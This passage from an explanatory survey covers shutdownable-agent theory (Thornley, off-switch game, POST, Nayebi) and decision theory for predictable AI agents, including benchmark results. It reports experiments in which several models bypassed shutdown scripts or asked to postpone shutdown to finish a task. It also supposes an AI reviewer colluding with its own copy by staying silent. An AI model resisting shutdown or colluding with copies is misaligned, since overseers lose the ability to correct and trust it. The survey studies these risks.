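Tampering with the button takes time and energy, but Thornley's third theorem shows that this will not always deter an agent. If an agent has complete preferences and ever accepts less now for more later, then in some cases it will also give up some progress toward its goal now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Designers cannot simply remove this patience, because it also makes the agent useful.

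Thornley uses the assumptions as a checklist, because a designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone must make it violate at least one of them. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to the button, but Thornley reports that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail. Another idea is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complex human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by working well.

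### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the agent a reason to want human control. In their off-switch game, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the robot's act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the good act and block the bad one, so deferring to that human has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to let the human control the switch, because the human has information that the robot lacks.

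Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, either blocking a good act or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e to the robot. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If e is higher, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts. In general, a robot that thinks an act is probably good should defer only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. The incentive to defer therefore fades as the robot grows more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified. This is a serious weakness, because people need the switch most when an agent is confidently wrong.

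Benavoli and colleagues recast the game so that the robot learns the human's utilities from the preferences the human reports. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. Forcing human raters to choose between incomparable options makes them look irrational and also weakens the robot's reason to defer. Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait, because the agent's decision to wait also gives the human information.

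### Neutrality about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four if both lives last an hour, but have no preference between making four in an hour and making a million in a day. Thornley defines preference purely by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Incomplete preferences need not make the agent exploitable, since it can make a plan and stick to it.

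Thornley argues that such an agent would not simply choose at random whether to comply when asked to shut down. A competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so whether it resists or complies, it gives some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one. The important question is whether it will give anything up to change those probabilities. Suppose an ice-cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley proves that an agent following the same principle never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

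Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a second step of paperclip-making more likely:

| | If it stops after step 1 | If it stops after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow shutdown** | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| **Resist shutdown** | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the rows one length at a time and allows shutdown, because doing so gives more paperclips in both columns. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the neutral agent adds up the utilities it expects for each length and ignores how likely each length is. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down.

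This proposal is attractive because it works even if the agent has the wrong goal. But the proof covers only situations in which resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Neutrality removes the agent's motive to live longer, but not any other motive for disabling the switch. Suppose the program that listens for the shutdown signal slows the agent's computer down. Deleting that program would let the agent make more paperclips however long it ran, so a neutral agent would delete it.

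To train agents in this way, developers have them play the same small game many times and reward them less for repeating a run length. In round i, a coin worth c earns λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two rounds earns 0.9 for a perfect long run in the third, or about 1.11 for a perfect short run. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. It maximises its expected reward by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as possible in either case.

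Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that each learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. With two standard training methods, the agents collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the length they chose. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward collected a smaller share, possibly because random choice reduces overfitting to the training grids. Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model on a multiple-choice version of the task. It always made the best choice for the length it chose and scored 0.96 for neutrality.

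The random choice therefore carries over to new grids and new prompts, and ordinary training methods can produce it. However, both scores measure only choices in which the agent can pick its length for certain, so the claim that such an agent would leave a real off switch alone still depends on Thornley's proof. Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

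### Putting obedience ahead of the task

Nayebi keeps complete preferences and separates obedience from the task. The approach starts from an impossibility result about an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward. Shutting down gives the agent zero reward from then on. One available action replaces all its future rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could otherwise earn. Some states that people consider catastrophic also carry a positive reward. This agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects a positive reward from continuing. It rewrites its reward whenever it can, and it will cause a catastrophe if doing so leads to a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every world of this kind.

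This result depends largely on the set-up, which rules out rewarding the agent for shutting down and assumes that the agent values a rewritten reward as highly as a real one. An agent that judged the future by its current goals would have no reason to rewrite them.

Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, in order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each objective gets a score and a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1, and acting without it scores −1. Suppose also that the off switch objective contributes 0 in both cases, and that avoiding irreversible effects scores at most 0. If the agent waits and the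 other three objectives go as badly as possible, the total is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it acts without approval and those three go perfectly, the total is only −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the agent waits.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, with suitable weights on the agent's objectives, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and does the task within those limits. If the agent has learned the objectives with small errors, the chance of a violation is also small. The agent still maximises a single weighted sum, but it avoids the impossibility result because its reward function directly rewards deference and the game has no action for rewriting rewards.

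The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Raising the weight on deference secures it only if the agent values a reward one step later at less than half as much as a reward now. For more patient agents, which are also the problem in Thornley's third theorem, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. An obedient agent that always asks permission can still do harm if its overseer always says yes. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the criteria, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

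Benavoli and colleagues suppose that an agent's utility has one part for its task and another for whether it shuts down. If the shutdown part is fixed, the agent prefers the same outcome whatever the human asks for, so it cannot be both shutdownable and useful. The shutdown part must therefore depend on the human's instruction. Benavoli and colleagues then make obeying that instruction infinitely more important than anything in the task. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, and they violate the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

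An infinite difference solves the problem on paper but causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. If abandoning its task would halve a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a shutdown instruction, the agent would have to abandon it, because no task can outweigh any reduction in that chance. The designer could tell the agent to ignore tiny probabilities, but would then have to choose a threshold, which is the kind of finite trade-off the infinite difference was meant to avoid. Nayebi's finite weights avoid this problem, but the designer has to set them correctly. Both proposals also need the agent to recognise what counts as disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from preference data.

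### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions whether any of this shows that people would struggle to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. The informal argument is that staying on helps with most goals. But an agent can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would set back many of them. Defenders of the argument need to say which goals the agent will have and how much weight it will give each.

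Thorstad's objection to the first theorem concerns conditional preferences, which here depend on whether someone has made a request. For example, Thorstad's dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but once asked to drop it, prefers to do so. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has made a request before the agent chooses. A request would give the agent evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying and tampering, so it would violate one of the theorem's assumptions. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley makes only the much weaker claim that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want.

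This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to Thornley's use of it as a guide to design. Thornley describes POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. A safeguard for those cases cannot depend on the agent caring about people's wishes.

Thorstad illustrates the loss of performance with a grid in which pressing a button gives the agent three more steps, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not having paid whether or not he is jailed, and who overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

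Thornley's 2025 paper had already answered a version of this comparison, using a case in which a shady character wants $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. A neutral agent has no similar preference for a longer life over a shorter one, so its reasoning is consistent. But this does not answer Thorstad's point about performance, because the agent's user may well care how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues concede that the total number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they do not use it because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer trajectories, and might then resist shutdown.

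How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If users decide when to stop it, they can leave it on. If the agent has to keep itself running, this is a real problem. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would not spend a minute recharging just to avoid shutdown, unless its designers had made recharging part of the job.

### Do current models stop when asked?

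In experiments first reported in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction took priority.

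In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a method for inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Models acting as judges were least able to recognise the SWE-chat tests as tests.

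In these tests, the models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their authorised operator. In separate runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the instructions that went with it. They also hid shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read during their work, where the right response is to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

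| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

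When models could not check whether a shutdown request was real, those that ignored planted requests tended to ignore real ones too. Fable 5 failed to stop for 23% of unsigned requests but always stopped when it could check the signature, which suggests that it was being cautious about who was giving the order. However, the instructions that accompanied the signature check also told the models how to stop, which may explain some of the difference. The planted requests were unsigned, so these runs do not show how well checking would protect against forged signatures.

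Some models disobeyed even after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When warned that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The models' stated reasons may not be the real ones, but an unfinished task does seem to make them less likely to obey an order to stop.

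These results do not test Thornley's first theorem, which is about influencing whether the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing tasks that users had given them, whereas the theory is most concerned with goals that an agent picks up in training without anyone intending it.

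### What is still open

No known design provably produces an agent that is patient and useful, accepts shutdown whatever its goals are, and can be created by ordinary training. For neutral agents, a theorist could work out exactly when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off, or find a further condition, simple enough to train, that also rules out resistance when it leaves the agent equally well off or better off. For agents with ranked objectives, the task is to extend Nayebi's guarantee to patient agents without capping their rewards so tightly that they stop being useful. Either kind of agent may write or train other agents. Nayebi requires these new agents to inherit the same objectives, but Thornley's three conditions do not cover them.

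A second open problem is whose shutdown requests an agent should obey. The theorems assume a button that the right people control, but a deployed agent receives text that may be forged. A definition of corrigibility for such an agent would have to specify how sure it must be that a request is genuine before it stops, given the harm that could come from wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing. This is an ordinary decision problem, except that an agent with the wrong goals would have a motive to find every request suspicious.

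A solution would let developers deploy an agent without being certain that its goals were right, because they could switch it off and correct it after a mistake. A proof that no trainable agent can meet all the conditions would also be useful. Developers would then know that they could not rely on an agent's preferences to keep the off switch working, and would have to put the switch where the agent cannot reach it.

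## How should an agent choose when its choice can be predicted?

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do when somebody has already predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. The question seldom comes up between people, who are hard to predict. But a developer, or anyone who steals the program, can run a copy of an AI agent in a simulation and see what it does. Developers also run many copies of one model at once, so an AI agent may have to deal with agents that reason exactly as it does.

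How an agent thinks about its copies could affect whether oversight works. Suppose developers ask an AI system to look for flaws in a plan that another copy of it wrote, and both copies have something to hide. The reviewer has a reason to say nothing if it treats its own silence as a sign that the other copy will also keep quiet when their roles are reversed. It would not have this reason if it took the other copy's behaviour as given.

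### Newcomb's problem

The standard example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. One box is better if p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000.

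An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose effects are best. Its choice can't affect a box that somebody has already filled or left empty. If the box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is true for every q, so a CDT agent always takes both boxes. One-boxers point out that they usually leave with $1,000,000. Two-boxers answer that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both, whether it was full or empty.

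A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. The copy will do whatever you do, but your choice does not cause its choice, so a CDT agent defects and an EDT agent cooperates. The two can also disagree when the match is imperfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an AI system dealing with its own programmers, who can predict it with 90% accuracy. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with someone who matches your choice 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and defecting earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An EDT agent cooperates whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

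### Blackmailing a program

EDT has its own weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with an AI agent that trades shares. The agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the agent's source code can predict it perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this.

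An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Because it is an agent that pays, it gets the message 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is about $100 million. A CDT agent refuses, and an agent that always refuses loses only 0.4% × $150 million, or $600,000, on average.

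In another case, a researcher threatens an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) with a computer virus. If released, the virus will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying costs less than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can predict this and therefore releases the virus, but would not have released it against an agent that was certain to refuse.

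### Functional and updateless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to handle all these cases. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already worked out what the procedure will output, so if the output is "take one box", that box contains the million. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the procedure runs twice with the same output, so the agent cooperates.

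In Wei Dai's earlier updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

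Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they have learned that the coin landed heads and no longer give weight to tails. A UDT agent pays, and so does an FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which treats an observation as an input to the decision procedure and does not use it to rule out tails.

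Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an equivalent game that makes paying look less strange. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his honest estimate. When Alice draws a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. That policy loses 50 cents on average, while never showing a card loses 25 cents. Alice therefore does better by hiding low cards too, so that hiding a high card doesn't reveal it.

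| | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Message about a scandal** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| **Virus already released** | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after heads** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A drawback of UDT is that the agent follows a plan it would have made when it knew less. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities. It also learns mathematical facts by working them out, and nobody knows how it should ignore those facts the way a UDT agent ignores the result of the coin flip.

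### What if a program did something it doesn't do?

FDT and UDT both depend on a calculation that nobody knows how to do in general. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input. To compare its options, an FDT agent has to suppose that its procedure gives some other output, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the agent learns nothing from the supposition. An account of what would follow from such a supposition is called a theory of logical counterfactuals.

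People seem to reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The statement "if P equalled NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail" would still seem true after someone proved that P does not equal NP.

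Their first attempt to formalize UDT borrows a method from CDT. A causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, a CDT agent cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value and follows the arrows leading out. For UDT, the graph needs an extra node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that runs it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate.

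The hard part is drawing the graph. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another program, even if someone wrote that program in a different language or deliberately disguised it. It would also have to draw the right arrows to programs that are only partly like it, such as an opponent that copies its move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Programs that never refer to the agent but tend to agree with it are harder still, and no known rule gives the arrows for them.

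#### The five-and-ten problem

Perhaps an agent could do without a graph and prove what each action leads to. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even when the choice is trivial. An agent that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", for some x and y. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

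The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove a statement P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will find the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
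3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The system can check steps 1 to 3 for itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it would earn nothing. That claim is technically true, but only because the agent turns down the $10. The proof is valid, so the agent has made no logical mistake and more thinking does not help.

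Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt avoids this trap by searching in a different order. The program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that one of its actions leads there, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. Against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action earns 5, then finds a proof that cooperating earns 3, so it cooperates. If its axioms could prove that it never takes some action, they could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The program would then take that action, contradicting the proof, unless another action really did lead to the best outcome.

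This protection works only when the program evaluates itself. If it evaluates another program that always outputs "Low", it may select "Medium" as the best output even when "High" is better. Because that other program never outputs "Medium", the statement "if this program outputs Medium, it gets the best outcome" is trivially provable. The evaluating program also needs unlimited computing power and certainty about what each action leads to.

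#### Troll Bridge

Another problem defeats proof search even when the program is evaluating itself. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, meaning that they prove a contradiction, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, which almost everyone believes to be consistent, so the agent should cross. Suppose it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields +10.

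1. Suppose the axioms prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It must also have found a proof that crossing leads to +10.
3. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent does not cross. But the axioms can also prove that it does cross, simply by following its program step by step. So the axioms are inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does lead to −10.
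5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent stays put.

The agent refuses to cross, so the troll never has to do anything. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski explains that the version for agents that use probabilities is troubling because such an agent refuses no matter how confident it was at the start that arithmetic is consistent. Refusing would be reasonable if the agent had serious doubts about arithmetic.

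#### Conditional probability

EDT agents use conditional probabilities, which are undefined for any action the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, and for such an action this is zero divided by zero.

If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, it can calculate the expected value of an action it is unlikely to take, but the result may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will turn left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, because it would be broken if it did so. If it turns left for that reason, it may be avoiding the better road for no good reason.

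Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random gives it real data about the results. But a rare random act can have different results from a habit. Suppose an employer hiring a security guard can read the applicants' source code. An agent that steals at random once in a thousand days may get away with it and may learn that stealing pays, but an agent that steals whenever it expects to profit won't get the job. Random trials are also dangerous when an action would be catastrophic, such as pressing a button that destroys the world.

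Demski's own proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* keeps part of EDT. Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose estimate of what would happen if it took an action differs from its estimate given that it takes the action. The two estimates should therefore agree in practice, but the agent need not calculate one from the other. At Troll Bridge, it could keep expecting +10 from crossing even when it supposes that somebody has proved otherwise. Step 3 then fails, because the agent could cross despite the proof without its axioms being inconsistent. Löb's theorem no longer applies, so the bad proof does not exist and the two estimates never differ. Demski had not found a concrete rule that makes them agree when they should.

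### Objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, with no chance of a repeat. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses, because agents who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz replies that the person is already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A commenter objected that a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed this person, but Schwarz's blackmailer is a very reliable predictor, not a perfect one.

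Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) say that its agents end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people you compare. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Among people in general, those known to refuse may do better because they are blackmailed less often, though even this could reverse if someone set out to punish FDT agents.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents do worse without any such enemy. In it, having a child would make you miserable, and your father, who also followed FDT, probably faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child, even though your decision can't affect whether you were born.

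Part of this dispute disappears when the person choosing is a developer. Schwarz asks what someone should do in a given situation, while a developer decides what kind of agent to build before any situation arises. As Soares and Fallenstein note, even CDT recommends building an agent that refuses to pay if blackmailers will be able to read its code. Schwarz suggests that designers instead keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent that cares about its copy's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one that is proud enough will not pay a blackmailer. The first change seems harmless, but developers may hesitate to build an AI system that is proud enough to take revenge.

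Functional decision theory (FDT) lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals, and this objection applies whatever example is chosen. Schwarz points out that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer in one problem should change its answers to other problems. If it should, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

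### Wei Dai's puzzles

Dai has also become less confident in UDT. In 2023 Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it was unclear whether UDT was even on the right track, and listed problems that it had uncovered. One was logical counterfactuals, and another was the race to make commitments before the other side does. The rest included:

- People care about themselves in particular, and not equally about every copy of themselves. An agent with such values would want to change them, and UDT assumes that it has none.
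- UDT turns questions about which of several copies you are into questions of preference. Dai asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.
- UDT requires an agent to know its own source code. People don't know theirs, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their choices are linked to anyone else's.
- In a population made up mostly of UDT agents, a few CDT agents can do better than the rest.

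The simplest version of the last puzzle has two FDT-like agents and one CDT agent. Two of the three are paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows what kind of agent the other is. Each FDT-like agent, if paired, has an even chance of meeting the other one. If their shared procedure outputs "cooperate", they get 3 from each other and 0 from the CDT agent, an average of 1.5. If it outputs "defect", they always get 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator, defects and gets 5.

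If the CDT agent reasoned like the other two, all three would cooperate and it would get 3, so it has no reason to change. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that FDT is simply an improvement on CDT. The result does not depend on there being three agents. With these payoffs, the FDT-like agents cooperate whenever more than a third of the opponents they might meet are like them, and a defector among them always gets more than they do. One commenter thought this no more puzzling than the fact that a cheat does well when everyone trusts them.

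Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for alignment, gave a longer reply based on a model that was then unpublished. In it, agents start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members demand. Three identical agents all end up cooperating. If one lowers its demands much more slowly, the other two may cooperate while it defects. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all may defect. A CDT agent could therefore switch to a version of Kosoy's theory that lowers its demands slowly, without losing anything.

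Kosoy also argued that no theory can do best against everyone. In Chicken, any sensible agent gives way to a rock, because the rock cannot give way. Two agents that follow the same ideal theory must share the gains symmetrically, so the rock does better against the theory than the theory does against itself. Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, and that it would be unsatisfying if an agent's stubbornness were an arbitrary choice. Kosoy thinks it is partly arbitrary, like the beliefs an agent starts with. During the exchange, Kosoy withdrew an earlier claim that such agents always avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

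### What language models do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published multiple-choice questions about such problems. Some tested whether a model could work out what CDT or EDT recommends, and others asked what the model itself would do. Models that did better on the first kind of question were more likely to favour one-boxing.

The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions: 407 have correct answers and 130 ask for the model's own view. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives a sample question in which Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with two clear boxes and must decide whether to buy a sleep mask. The mask could be worth a great deal to an EDT agent, which takes one box only if it can't see what is inside. On the questions with correct answers, random guessing scores 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, according to *Introducing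 the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

A model's understanding of the theories does not determine which one it will follow. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in 2025 that all the leading models recommended taking one box. In pilot tests, they seemed less likely to cooperate with a copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the two problems have the same structure. The wording of the prompt also matters. In one informal test in 2026, Claude Fable took both boxes by default and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

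Models that score higher on the benchmark's questions with correct answers tend to favour CDT less. The correlation is 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The benchmark's developers don't know why. Better reasoning might lead models away from CDT, or newer models might have been trained on more online writing by people who reject it. Most of the questions do not separate EDT from FDT, but when asked directly, models typically say they prefer FDT or UDT.

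Some kinds of training move models towards CDT instead. Researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, scoring each attempt against a group of other attempts at the same game. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. If 80% of the group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points and a defector averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The training rewards attempts that beat the group's average, so it favours defection until everyone defects and scores 0. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory in an abstract discussion. Of its answers to the 130 questions about its own views, 24 changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT.

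The set-up was artificial, designed to produce the effect with few resources. But the mechanism is general, because a training method that compares each attempt with the others treats the others as fixed, as an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) does. Developers who train many agents together may be unintentionally choosing a decision theory for them.

### Can the question wait?

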